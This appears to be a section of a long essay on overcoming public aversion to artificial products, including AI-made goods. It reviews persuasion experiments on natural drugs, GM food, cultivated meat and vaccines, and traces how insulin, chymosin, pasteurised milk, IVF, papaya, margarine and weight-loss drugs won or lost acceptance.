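A legislature can require good trials of an AI product, but people may still not want one that passes. The argument's last premise is that nobody can overcome this aversion cheaply and soon. Researchers have tested several cheap methods, mostly on drugs, vaccines, genetically modified food and cultivated meat. Many change what people say in the next few minutes, but few researchers have checked whether the change lasts or affects what people do.

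### Explaining the bias

Meier and colleagues tested whether telling people about naturalness bias weakens it, in two studies with 350 and 356 participants. Participants imagined having a medical problem that required a natural or a synthetic drug. In half the conditions, they also read an appeal to reason, with an explanation of the bias and a reminder that either kind of drug can be good or bad, depending on the circumstances. People who read the appeal, whether strong or weak, had a weaker preference for the natural drug than those who did not.

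The appeal seems to have worked by changing how safe and effective people thought the drugs were, so it may do little for people who value naturalness for its own sake. Participants also read the appeal just before making an imaginary choice, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Meier and colleagues did not test the appeal on the people they offered real painkillers.

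### Teaching the science

Earlier attempts to change people's minds about genetically modified food stressed its benefits or its low risk, and opinion became more polarised. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) instead taught students how genetic modification works, without telling them whether the food was safe.

The researchers randomly divided 231 American undergraduates into two groups. For three weeks, one group spent about 20 minutes a week on online lessons about genes, DNA and genetic modification, while the other had similar lessons on nutrition. Both groups answered the same questions a week before the lessons began and a week after they ended.

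| Average score | Genetics group, before | Genetics group, after | Nutrition group, before | Nutrition group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to modified food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

At the end, the genetics group's attitude to genetically modified food was 0.41 standard deviations more favourable than the nutrition group's, a good result for an hour of teaching. According to the University of Rochester, 68% of the students who learned the science said they would definitely eat such food, although only 40% had a positive attitude to it.

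It is unclear how long the improvement lasted, because nobody surveyed the students again. The lessons made no difference on a test of how readily the students associated modified food with pleasant words, so some may have kept an uneasy feeling that they no longer agreed with. The lessons were not aimed at the preference for natural food, which in an earlier survey of 677 people predicted attitudes to modified food more than twice as strongly as knowledge of the technology did.

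Similar lessons could explain how an AI system proposes a molecule and how chemists and doctors then test it. But an accurate lesson about other AI products might make people more wary. For example, someone who learns how a chatbot produces its answers will also learn why it sometimes invents facts.

### Telling people what experts think

Jonathon McPhetres told The Western Producer (*More knowledge changes GM attitudes*) that simply saying scientists consider genetically modified food safe "doesn't work". Wider evidence suggests that such messages have a small effect on belief. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on messages about scientific consensus, covering climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. The messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by about 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only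 0.12.

Telling people what doctors thought worked better in a Czech trial. Vojtěch Bartoš, Michal Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. Most of the public thought far fewer did, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers gave the true figure to a random half of a representative sample of 2,101 people, then followed everyone for nine months. The vaccination rate was about four to five percentage points higher among those told the figure, and the gap lasted.

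This trial measured self-reported behaviour, and over a much longer period than most trials. It probably worked because people had been badly wrong about a group they trusted and soon had a decision to make. Someone who thinks doctors are part of a conspiracy would have little reason to change their mind.

### Messages about cultivated meat

*Effective strategies for overcoming the naturalistic heuristic* (Macdonald and Vivalt, 2017) compared three messages in favour of cultivated meat. One argued against the idea that natural things are good, one described what other people do or think, and one "embraced" unnaturalness by pointing out that people already enjoy many unnatural foods. Half the participants also read real comments from people who disliked the meat for being unnatural.

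The comments still had an effect 10 weeks later. The benefits of the messages that attacked the idea or described other people faded quickly, and only the message embracing unnaturalness offset the comments over the whole period. Vivalt, who strongly supports cultivated meat, writes that the comments had a bigger effect than any of the messages. She warns that meat producers could run similar negative campaigns if cultivated meat threatened them.

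In *Strategies for overcoming aversion to unnaturalness*, Bryant, Anderson and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test with 1,185 American adults. Each person read one of four messages that the researchers had developed with the industry and its supporters.

| Main point of the message | Attitude to cultivated meat (1 to 7) | Willingness to try it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meat is unnatural | 5.07 | 3.98 |
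| Cultivated meat has benefits (naturalness not mentioned) | 4.98 | 3.91 |
| Cultivated meat is natural | 4.78 | 3.81 |
| Being natural doesn't make a thing good | 4.70 | 3.81 |

The differences in willingness to try the meat could all be due to chance. But people who read that being natural doesn't make a thing good had reliably worse attitudes, by 0.22 standard deviations, than those who read only about benefits. The message about naturalness did not even convince its readers that naturalness was unimportant.

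This message did surprisingly badly, given that it pointed out that people have altered rice, tomatoes and milk, much like the most successful message in the other study. One reason may be that it began with "You might think that clean meat is unnatural". Only about a third of participants agreed that the meat was unnatural, so the message may have suggested the objection to people who hadn't thought of it. It was also harder for this message to do well because it was compared with one that used the same space to describe benefits. Advertisers should probably not mention that a product is unnatural to customers who haven't yet heard this objection.

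### Names

Companies can also change the name. Bryant and Barnett (2019), in *What's in a name?*, gave each of 185 people one of four names for cultivated meat and asked what came to mind. Of the responses to "lab grown meat", 16% concerned artificiality and 14% disgust. "Clean meat" made people think of health, good taste and even naturalness. Everyone then read a description of the product that differed only in the name, and rated the product from 1 to 5.

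| Name | Attitude | Intention to try, buy and eat it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean meat | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Animal free meat | 3.34 | 3.08 |
| Cultured meat | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Lab grown meat | 2.76 | 2.58 |

The gap in attitude between the best and worst names is about 0.8 standard deviations, far more than the effect of any message in the larger study. There were only 40 to 49 people per name, so the true gap could be much smaller. The top three names did not differ reliably, so the safest advice is to avoid "lab grown".

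A later experiment supports this advice. *Beyond «lab-grown»*, from the Swiss university ZHAW, reports that Americans and Germans were more likely to choose the meat, and would pay more for it, when it was labelled "cultured" or "cultivated" instead of "lab-grown". People with a strong fear of new foods tended to reject it under any name.

An appealing name can be less informative. In an experiment described in the Good Food Institute's *How we talk about meat grown without animals*, Americans found "cell-based meat" less appealing than "clean", "cultured", "craft" or "slaughter-free" meat. But "cell-based" and "slaughter-free" did best at describing the product and distinguishing it from ordinary meat. "Slaughter-free" did well on both counts, so companies don't always have to choose between an attractive name and a clear one.

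### Vermont's labels

In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to make companies label genetically engineered food. The labels said only that the food was produced or partially produced with genetic engineering. A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared surveys in Vermont with surveys in the rest of the country, covering 7,871 people in all. The Vermont surveys measured opposition to the food and the others measured concern about it, both on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest.

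| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Opinion might have changed everywhere for reasons other than the labels, so Kolodinsky and Lusk used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont. After the labels appeared, average opposition fell by 0.24 points in Vermont and rose by 0.04 elsewhere, so Vermont's fell by 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country. If Vermont would otherwise have followed the trend elsewhere, the labels reduced opposition by about 7%.

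The study's headline figure of 19% comes from a version of the calculation that gives each place its own trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so this version also counts the end of that rise as an effect of the labels, though the rise might have ended anyway.

Even the smaller figure depends on the March 2016 survey, when opposition in Vermont was unusually high and the Senate was debating a bill to block the state's law. Between March 2014 and March 2017, opposition in Vermont fell by only 0.03 points, while concern elsewhere did not change. The surveys also asked Vermonters whether they supported or opposed modified ingredients, but asked other Americans how worried they were that modified food was a health hazard. The comparison removes any constant difference between the two questions, but not the effect of a news story that changes the answers to one more than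 the other.

The study is therefore weak evidence that labels reduce opposition, but better evidence that they don't necessarily alarm shoppers. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control or increase their trust. Lusk told Wallheimer that seeing the label on a brand they already trust may also reassure shoppers.

Familiarity could explain why labels do more harm in the experiments on AI writing. Vermont shoppers found the label on cereal they had eaten for years without trouble, whereas readers saw the AI label on an unfamiliar story. The researchers also measured different things. Shoppers in Vermont could have become less opposed to genetic engineering in general and still have chosen the box without a label. Finally, a label that looks ordinary on half the products in a shop looks like a warning on one of two otherwise identical products.

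### Tasting

In *The effect of information content on acceptance of cultured meat*, Rolland, Markus and Post (2020) had 193 Dutch adults read about cultured meat's benefits to society, its benefits to the consumer, or its quality and taste. Each person then tasted two pieces of hamburger, one labelled "conventional" and the other "cultured". Both were ordinary beef.

Average acceptance, on a scale from 3 to 15, rose from 10.3 to 11.5 after people read the information and to 12.1 after they tasted the burgers. Everyone ate the "cultured" piece, and on average they thought it tasted slightly better. Afterwards, 58% said they would pay more for cultured meat, with an average premium of 37%.

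The participants had volunteered for a meat tasting, and all of them received both the information and the food. Some of the increase could have come from participants answering the same questions three times in an hour and guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Mark Post, one of the three researchers, also worked for the cultivated-meat company Mosa Meat.

In a 2025 experiment in Singapore, all participants, including a group that read nothing, tasted three identical chicken nuggets labelled as conventional, plant-based and cultivated, according to Faunalytics' *Education And Taste-Testing Show Promise For Promoting Cultivated Meat*. Protein Production Technology's *Tasting plus positive messaging lifts acceptance of cell-cultivated meat in Singapore* (2025) reports that acceptance of cultivated chicken rose only among people who had also read about its benefits, so a pleasant taste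 alone seems not to be enough to raise acceptance.

Both experiments assume that cultivated meat will taste like ordinary meat. FoodNavigator's *Do consumers like the taste of cultivated meat?* (2025) describes a public tasting of Upside's cultivated chicken in Florida, four days before the state's ban took effect. Of the tasters, 58% liked it and 11% did not. They may have been unusually sympathetic, since the company presented the event as a defence of freedom. Green Queen's *Aleph Farms's Cultivated Meat Matches Beef in Consumer Taste Tests* reports the company's claim that people who didn't know what they were eating chose its cultivated beef as often as ordinary beef. If that is right, taste may not be a lasting obstacle, although a blind test can't show how people would react to the label.

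### AI-made goods

Telling people that a human checked an AI product reassures them only some of the time. In the studies described earlier, professional oversight made patients more willing to use an AI device, but human involvement did not improve ratings of AI's medical advice or stories. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who said nothing. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust.

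Giving people some control may work better. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. A little under half chose the algorithm when they couldn't change its forecasts, and roughly 70% did when they could adjust them slightly. A patient might similarly accept an AI system's treatment plan more readily if she and her doctor could change parts of it.

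A free trial is another promising method. In two of the earlier experiments, AI labels made little difference to what people would pay for a computer game they had already played or a story they had already started. Neither experiment compared these people with others who had no trial, so something other than the trial may explain the result. A trial can also put people off if they see the AI make a mistake.

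Letting people try a product works much better for some goods than for others. A person can tell within an hour whether a painkiller works, but someone who takes a vaccine and stays healthy can't tell whether she would have become ill without it.

AI can also persuade people, as Amodei hopes. Neil Sehgal and colleagues (2025) tested this on 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. A three-minute conversation with a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100, compared with no message. Official health leaflets worked at least as well, and their effect lasted at least 45 days, while the chatbot's faded within 15.

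### Persuading, nudging and not telling

Giving people accurate information leaves the decision with them. Amanda Dillard, who worked on the drug experiments with Meier, says in Grand Valley State University's *Are natural drugs better?* that the goal is to help people "make the best decisions for themselves". By this standard, a lesson about naturalness bias has not failed if someone thinks it over and still takes the natural drug.

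Some of the messages in these experiments fall short of that standard. Telling people that ordinary meat is unnatural may sell cultivated meat, but it encourages them to judge food by its naturalness, and people who judged drugs the same way would think worse of synthetic ones. In the Dutch tasting study, acceptance rose most among people who read about benefits to the consumer, but their text said that the national food safety authority had approved cultured meat. This was false in 2017, as no country approved cultured meat until 2020.

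A nudge presents a choice differently without removing an option or changing its price. A doctor will probably meet less resistance to a good synthetic drug if she recommends it alone than if she also shows the patient a natural one. This seems fair if she thinks the synthetic drug is best, would discuss the natural one if asked, and would be willing to explain her approach to the patient.

Not telling people how a product was made is harder to defend when they need that information to follow their own values. A Muslim diner may want to know where the cells in cultivated meat came from, and a reader may want her money to go to a human writer. A seller has no right to dismiss these wishes as mere bias. The information can also matter for safety, since a person allergic to salmon needs to know that cultivated salmon is still salmon. *Nomenclature of cell-cultivated meat & seafood products*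 describes an experiment that tested whether people could tell from a product's name if it was safe for someone with an allergy.

The case for saying nothing about AI's role is strongest for a product like an AI-designed pill that has passed full trials, because the designer makes no difference to the patient's risks. A compulsory notice on the box could make patients suspect a danger that the trials had not found, and some might refuse a drug they need. But the company should answer truthfully when asked, and could publish AI's role where interested patients can find it.

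Hiding AI's role also carries a practical risk. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health service Koko, announced that AI had helped write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. He said recipients had rated these messages higher than ones written by humans alone, but that the messages stopped working once recipients learned that a machine had helped. Schilke and Reimann found that people who used AI lost more of others' trust when someone else exposed their use of it than when they disclosed it themselves.

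Suppose, as an invented example, that a company would lose 6% of its customers if it disclosed its use of AI, and 30% if it hid this and a journalist exposed it. The company would then lose more customers on average by hiding its use of AI whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%. This calculation leaves out the harm to other companies whose customers become suspicious. For vaccines that harm could be serious, because general suspicion already seems to cause more refusals than naturalness bias does.

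### Which methods have the best evidence

The table ranks the methods from best tested to worst tested, so a method can rank high even if its effect is small.

| Method | Main evidence | Last measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people what doctors think | Randomised Czech trial | Nine months later | More people vaccinated |
| Teaching how the technology works | McPhetres and colleagues | One week after the last lesson | Better attitudes |
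| Avoiding an off-putting name | Bryant and Barnett, ZHAW | Same session in the first study | Better attitudes and more hypothetical purchases |
| Tasting together with information | Singapore experiment | Same session | Higher stated acceptance |
| Explaining or attacking the bias | Meier and colleagues, Bryant and colleagues, Macdonald and Vivalt | Up to 10 weeks later | Helped with drugs, but faded or backfired with meat |
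| Mandatory labels | Kolodinsky and Lusk | Eight months later | Opposition fell, then returned to about its 2014 level |

The evidence conflicts on whether telling people that a human reviewed an AI product helps persuade them, and the evidence on free trials is indirect, so it is hard to judge how well either works.

The Czech method would be easy to copy for an AI-designed vaccine. After the large trials, researchers could ask thousands of doctors whether they trusted the vaccine and publish the results. The results would help only if most of the doctors trusted the vaccine and the public had thought that most did not.

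## How earlier artificial products won acceptance

Persuasion experiments follow people for months at most, but some artificial products took decades to win acceptance. Their histories also include things that are hard to reproduce in an experiment, such as opposition from a rival industry. Useful points of comparison are who gained from each product, how visible the artificial step was, what people could use instead, who opposed the product and how long acceptance took.

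Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argues that unacknowledged economic worries often lie behind disputes about health, morals and the environment. According to TWAS, a science academy for developing countries, Juma thinks resistance typically comes from people in established industries and social orders who fear losing their place, rather than from a fear of new things.

The other account comes from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation interested in replacing animal farming. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us?* (Mohorčich, 2018) puts more weight on how companies behave, how people describe the product and which firms in the supply chain have the most power. Mohorčich thinks unnaturalness alone doesn't cause a widespread backlash, but can when combined with other worries, such as corporate control of food. Mohorčich calls the evidence that large benefits help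 a technology "far from decisive".

### Insulin from bacteria

Until the 1980s, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 scientists got bacteria to make human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly developed it into a medicine called Humulin. Britain approved it in August 1982 and the United States in October. The American approval took five months, compared with an average of 31.5 months, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025).

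*Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin* (Chance and Frank, 1993) reports that more than two million people were using Humulin, Lilly's biosynthetic human insulin, eleven years after its introduction. In the United States it had more users than all other insulins combined. Chance and Frank both worked for Lilly, which had wanted a new source of insulin because it expected a worldwide shortage of animal insulin by the end of the century.

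Trials do not support the idea that patients accepted Humulin because it was clearly better for them. *'Human' insulin versus animal insulin in people with diabetes mellitus* (Richter and Neises, 2005) reviewed 45 trials with 2,156 participants and found no clinically relevant difference between human and animal insulin. Companies had introduced human insulin without proof that it was better than purified pig insulin. The main gain was a secure supply, which an individual patient would not have noticed.

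Some patients objected to human insulin. *A Little Bit of History*, by the patients' campaign group IDDT, says that more than 80% of insulin users in Britain switched to it, mostly for no good clinical reason. Nearly 3,000 people wrote to the British Diabetic Association about problems, including the loss of the warning signs that their blood sugar was dangerously low. *Hypoglycaemia and human insulin*, an article in a British drug bulletin, reported that several hundred patients were preparing to sue, and that more of the switches had resulted from promotional pressure than from clinical need.

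Berger (1987), a diabetes specialist, argued in *Human insulin* that the complaints had other causes, such as patients trying harder to lower their blood sugar after a change of treatment. In one of his trials, 12 patients used each kind of insulin for three weeks without knowing which they were taking, and could not tell the difference. Richter and Neises also found no difference in episodes of low blood sugar, but most of the trials were of poor quality and none properly studied quality of life.

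Doctors and manufacturers largely drove the switch from animal insulin to human insulin. By 1987, companies in some countries had stopped selling animal insulin. Lilly, the leading American company, had long sold animal insulin and now sold the new kind too, so it had no reason to fight the change. The name probably also helped. Although bacteria made the new insulin, "human insulin" may well sound more natural to a patient than insulin from a pig.

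Opponents had some success against the factories. The German company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make engineered insulin in Frankfurt, but local opposition and a 1989 court ruling helped delay production until 1998. German patients could use imported engineered insulin in the meantime, so the protest affected domestic manufacturing more than access to the medicine.

### The enzyme in cheese

Cheesemakers curdle milk with rennet, which traditionally comes from the stomachs of calves. The Vegetarian Resource Group says calf rennet became scarce and expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, as people ate less veal and more cheese. Companies then put the gene for chymosin, rennet's main active enzyme, into microbes.

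The Food and Drug Administration approved the engineered enzyme in March 1990 after 28 months of review, making it the first genetically engineered product Americans could legally eat. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Approves 1st Genetically Engineered Product for Food* (1990) reports that dairy industry officials welcomed it. British ministers cleared it for vegetarian cheese in May 1991, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament.

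According to Scientific American's *Do GMO Opponents Have a Problem with Cheese?*, 80% to 90% of hard cheese made in the United States now contains milk curdled with chymosin from genetically modified microbes. Shoppers rarely know this. Most regulators do not count chymosin as an ingredient, and the microbial version is chemically indistinguishable from the calf's. Vegetarians got cheese made without killing a calf, but most other shoppers gained nothing they could see or taste.

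Juma's account explains this case well. The dairy industry had the money and organisation to fight an artificial product, as it had shown with margarine, but the enzyme solved a problem for cheesemakers. The case is weaker evidence of whether shoppers would have accepted it, because few of them ever had to decide.

### Pasteurised milk

Pasteurisation heats milk enough to kill most dangerous bacteria. In the late nineteenth century, raw milk spread tuberculosis, typhoid and other diseases, and was especially dangerous for babies. The New York businessman Nathan Straus began supplying pasteurised milk to poor families in 1893. In 1908 Chicago became the first American city to pass a compulsory pasteurisation law, but no state required pasteurisation everywhere until Michigan did in 1948.

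Small dairies objected to the cost of pasteurizing equipment. Some doctors preferred raw milk from inspected farms and thought heating would let farmers sell dirty milk. Others said heat made milk less nourishing, and they were partly right. Heating destroys some of the vitamin C, and babies who lived on heated milk sometimes developed scurvy. Doctors eventually learned to prevent this with orange juice, so the objection led to a better way of using the product.

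Users could not easily see the benefit of pasteurised milk, because a mother whose baby stayed healthy could not tell whether pasteurisation was the reason. They also had an attractive substitute in raw milk, which was familiar and whose taste many people preferred. Pasteurised milk won acceptance largely because cities and states restricted raw milk, after about half a century of argument.

In 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 47% of American adults knew that raw milk is less safe than pasteurised milk. But in Food and Drug Administration surveys in 2016 and 2019, 4.4% had drunk raw milk in the previous year. Most people who don't know that pasteurised milk is safer evidently drink it anyway, because it is what shops sell.

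### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) combines egg and sperm outside the body. Newspapers drew attention to this artificial step by calling the children "test-tube babies". Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work in 1971, partly because of ethical concerns. The Catholic Church opposed IVF, and some scientists feared that the children would have serious abnormalities.

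Louise Brown, the first child born after IVF, was born healthy in July 1978. A Gallup poll the next month found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. Such quick approval suggests that many people had no firm moral objection, or that the birth of a healthy baby outweighed any objection they had. By 2023, IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 70% of Americans thought access to IVF was a good thing and 8% thought it was a bad thing.

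For many couples the alternative was to have no biological child, so the benefit was large and easy to see. No industry lost much business. The churches that objected were defending a moral view, which counts against Juma's account unless "social orders" is broad enough to include any religion that takes a position on the issue.

Opponents can still disrupt the use of a product after it has become popular. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a state law on wrongful death, and several clinics stopped IVF treatment. The strongly anti-abortion legislature passed legal protection for clinics within three weeks. Patients in the middle of treatment had an urgent reason to demand it, whereas cultivated meat had no such defenders when states banned it.

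### Hawaii's papaya

In 1992 growers found papaya ringspot virus in Puna, the district that produced most of Hawaii's papayas. The harvest there fell from about 53 million pounds that year to 27 million in 1998. Dennis Gonsalves, a plant scientist from Hawaii who worked at Cornell University, and his colleagues had made papaya plants resistant to the virus by inserting one of its genes.

Growers received the first seeds free in May 1998. In a survey the following year, 90% of them had obtained seeds, and by 2001 the Puna harvest was back to about 40 million pounds. The resistant papaya eventually covered more than three-quarters of the state's papaya land. Growers could see the benefit by comparing healthy trees with dying ones, and in infected areas they had no good substitute.

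Juma's book argues that new technologies get more local support "where the business models include provisions for inclusive innovation" (quoted in a blog review by Bates, 2016). Free seeds from a university team are a good example. But a non-profit origin isn't enough. Golden Rice also came from public institutions, and a Philippine court still stopped it.

Engineered papaya did not benefit every grower. Organic farmers worried about pollen from engineered trees, and farmers who sold to Japan had to keep their fruit separate until Japan approved the engineered kind in 2011. Still, Hawaii County exempted papaya when it banned the open-air growing of engineered crops in 2013. The exemption suggests that even politicians who distrusted genetic engineering did not want to take away a crop that local farmers relied on. Federal courts later struck down the ban.

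### The purée that lost its place

Purée made from genetically modified tomatoes went on sale in Britain in February 1996. The tomatoes softened more slowly, so fewer rotted and the purée was cheaper to make. Sainsbury Archive's *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* (1996) says Sainsbury's began selling it in 100 stores. Safeway sold it too, and both supermarkets labelled it as genetically modified.

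*A puree genius at his work* (Goddard, 1998) reports that shoppers had bought 1.6 million cans of the purée by July 1998. A 170-gram can cost 29p, the same as 142 grams of ordinary purée, so it was about a sixth cheaper by weight. In some stores it sold better than ordinary purée. But 1.6 million cans over two and a half years is only about one for every 36 people in Britain, so most people there had probably never tried it.

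Quaife, in *Big brother doesn't understand you*, argues that the purée was never as popular as the sales suggested. He interviewed people involved in the launch. One said his company had chosen stores with many students, who bought the cheapest purée and were more open to new things. Another said a few people had pushed the supplier to cut the price by two pence. Shoppers in a hurry may also have missed the label, and some who disliked the technology thought it could not be stopped.

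Quaife is right that the sales can't show what the whole country thought. But he goes too far in suggesting there was possibly "virtually no support for the product itself", because a lower price is a real reason to like a purée. Some buyers were probably like the French shoppers who would accept modified food at a discount but did not prefer it.

Opinion then became much more hostile. Mohorčich cites surveys in which opposition to modified food rose from 33% to just over 50% in Britain between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In March 1999 Sainsbury's announced it would remove modified ingredients from its own-brand food. The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reports that Marks and Spencer and Iceland had already made similar decisions. The purée soon disappeared from the shops, though nobody had shown that it harmed anyone.

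Mad cow disease is a popular explanation for the change. In March 1996, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of official reassurance. The admission damaged trust in food regulators, but it can't fully explain the change, because Mohorčich reports that the purée outsold all its competitors that summer.

Burke, who chaired the committee that had assessed the purée for the government, writes in *Unnaturally concerned* that shoppers seemed unconcerned about it. He writes that controversy came when the American company Monsanto's modified soya entered the food supply unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Mohorčich adds that a director at Zeneca, the company behind the purée, had warned Monsanto that unlabelled shipments would be "a huge disaster".

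In the debate *Gmos And Biotechnology* (Hansard, 2000), Michael Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, blamed scare stories and the lack of a visible benefit. He said people also heard claims that mobile phones were dangerous, but didn't complain because the phones were so useful. That may be why shoppers let the purée go so easily, since they lost only a few pence per can if a supermarket removed it.

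The purée's makers had labelled it, explained it and priced it well, but anger about another company's soya still harmed it. Hostility to one AI product could spread to others in the same way because they share the label "AI".

### Margarine

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869, when Napoleon III wanted a cheap substitute for butter. The original recipe used beef fat and milk. Poor families gained most because margarine cost much less than butter, and dairy farmers stood to lose.

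American dairy farmers had a reasonable complaint at first, since some grocers sold margarine as butter. Clear labels would have solved that problem, but the dairy industry won much stronger measures. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and required manufacturers and sellers to buy expensive licences. In 1902 it raised the tax on artificially coloured margarine to ten cents a pound, when butter cost roughly 30 cents a pound. By then 32 states had banned yellow margarine, and a few had tried to make companies dye it pink. Annual consumption fell from about 120 million pounds to 48 million.

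Dairies often added yellow colouring to butter in winter, when it was pale. The margarine laws therefore protected shoppers only from the colour that made margarine attractive, not from artificial colour in general. Many families bought white margarine with a packet of dye and mixed it in at home.

In 1943 the dairy industry attacked an Iowa State College pamphlet that defended margarine as a wartime substitute for butter. According to a Cato Institute review of Juma's book, the industry pressured the college's president to suppress the pamphlet. Theodore Schultz, who led the college's economics department and later won a Nobel Prize, left for the University of Chicago.

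Margarine won acceptance partly because some American farmers came to profit from it. By the 1940s American manufacturers made it mostly from cottonseed and soya oil, so cotton and soya growers wanted the taxes on it repealed. Wartime butter rationing had also led many families to try it. Congress repealed the federal taxes in 1950, and in the late 1950s Americans began eating more margarine than butter. Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1948, and Quebec did not allow it to be yellow until 2008.

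Many margarines turned out to be harmful, which complicates the story of a selfish industry that kept a cheap food from the poor for about 80 years. Manufacturers made vegetable oil solid by adding hydrogen to it, and this process, called partial hydrogenation, created trans fats. In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan showed that trans fats raise the harmful kind of cholesterol and lower the protective kind. In 1993 Walter Willett and colleagues reported on about 85,000 American nurses they had followed for eight years. Those who ate the most trans fat had a 50% higher risk of coronary heart disease than those who ate the least.

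For decades, many doctors recommended margarine over butter because it contained less saturated fat. Shoppers who followed this advice and switched to a hard margarine high in trans fat may have made their diets worse. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration decided that partially hydrogenated oils, which contain trans fat, were no longer generally recognised as safe, and most uses had to end by 2018.

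The people who resisted margarine were therefore partly right, but the dairy lobby deserves little credit for that. The first bans and taxes came before manufacturers used hydrogenation. None of the laws distinguished margarine with trans fat from margarine without it, and vegetable shortening, which also contained plenty of trans fat, never faced comparable taxes. Butter's saturated fat also raises cholesterol, so keeping people on butter probably prevented only part of the harm.

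A shopper who avoided margarine simply because it was new and highly processed had a better argument. She could not have known about trans fats, but she could have guessed that nobody had studied the product for long enough. Avoiding it would have made little difference to a rich family, though a poor family would have lost a cheap source of calories. Manufacturers could remove the trans fats once scientists had identified the harm, and most margarines today contain very little, so earlier long-term studies would have done much more good than a tax on yellow dye.

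### Weight-loss injections

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, imitates a hormone that reduces appetite. Engineered yeast makes the main part of the molecule, and chemists then modify it. Users usually inject themselves once a week, and many feel sick at first. Diet and exercise are the natural alternative, and some people regard the drug as cheating. In theory, naturalness bias should be a serious obstacle to its adoption.

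Demand was so high that semaglutide was in short supply in the United States from 2022 until early 2025. Gallup found that 5.8% of American adults were taking such drugs for weight loss in February 2024, and 12.4% in the autumn of 2025. In November 2025, a poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 18% had taken one at some point, for weight loss or another condition.

Liraglutide, an older drug that works in a similar way, can help readers estimate roughly how large the benefit had to be. It has been available in the United States for weight loss since 2014.

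| Drug | Injection | Average weight loss in a major trial | Loss with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liraglutide | Daily | 8.0% after 56 weeks | 2.6% | 5.4 points |
| Semaglutide | Weekly | 14.9% after 68 weeks | 2.4% | 12.5 points |

Compared with a placebo, a person who weighs 100 kilograms would lose about 5 more kilograms on liraglutide and between 12 and 13 more on semaglutide. Liraglutide sold reasonably well, but demand for it never came close to demand for semaglutide. The threshold for mass enthusiasm may therefore lie between those two figures, at least for an expensive injection. But semaglutide also needs fewer injections and had far more publicity, so the extra weight loss can't explain the whole difference in demand.

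Approval still depends on why someone takes the drug. In a 2024 Pew survey of Americans who had heard of these drugs, 53% thought they were a good option for people with obesity or a related health condition, but only 12% thought so for other people who wanted to lose weight. Respondents may have sensibly weighed side effects against a smaller benefit, or they may have felt that healthy people should lose weight by their own effort.

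Naturalness bias persists. In 2023, social media users promoted berberine, a plant compound, as "nature's Ozempic", although the evidence for it is weak and any weight loss is small. In a 2025 study of about 125,000 American patients who started Ozempic or similar drugs, roughly 65% of those without diabetes stopped within a year. Cost and side effects are more likely reasons than a dislike of artificial products, since these patients had already chosen to start.

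### Testing the pattern

Perhaps people accept an artificial product if it clearly benefits them, someone they trust recommends or supplies it, and there is no attractive substitute. The table shows how well each case meets these conditions.

| Product | Benefit the user can notice | Trusted intermediary | No attractive substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered insulin | Small | Doctors | Not at first | Leading American insulin within 11 years |
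| Chymosin | Small, except for vegetarians | Cheesemakers | Yes, for cheesemakers | Used in most American hard cheese |
| Pasteurised milk | Small | Health officials | No | Standard after about 50 years |
| IVF | Very large | Doctors | Yes, for many couples | Majority support within weeks |
| Resistant papaya | Large for growers | University scientists | Yes, in infected areas | Most growers obtained seeds within two years |
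| Tomato purée | Slightly lower price | Supermarkets, until 1999 | No | Gone after about three years |
| Margarine | Much lower price | Doctors, but only later | No | Overtook butter after about 80 years |
| Weight-loss injections | Large | Doctors | Partly, since diets often fail | One adult in eight within about four years of Wegovy's approval |

IVF and papaya meet all three conditions, and people accepted both quickly. But insulin, chymosin and pasteurised milk succeeded without a benefit that most users could notice. A clear benefit isn't sufficient either. Mohorčich gives the example of smallpox vaccination, which protected people from a terrible disease but still met strong resistance, including cartoons and protests.

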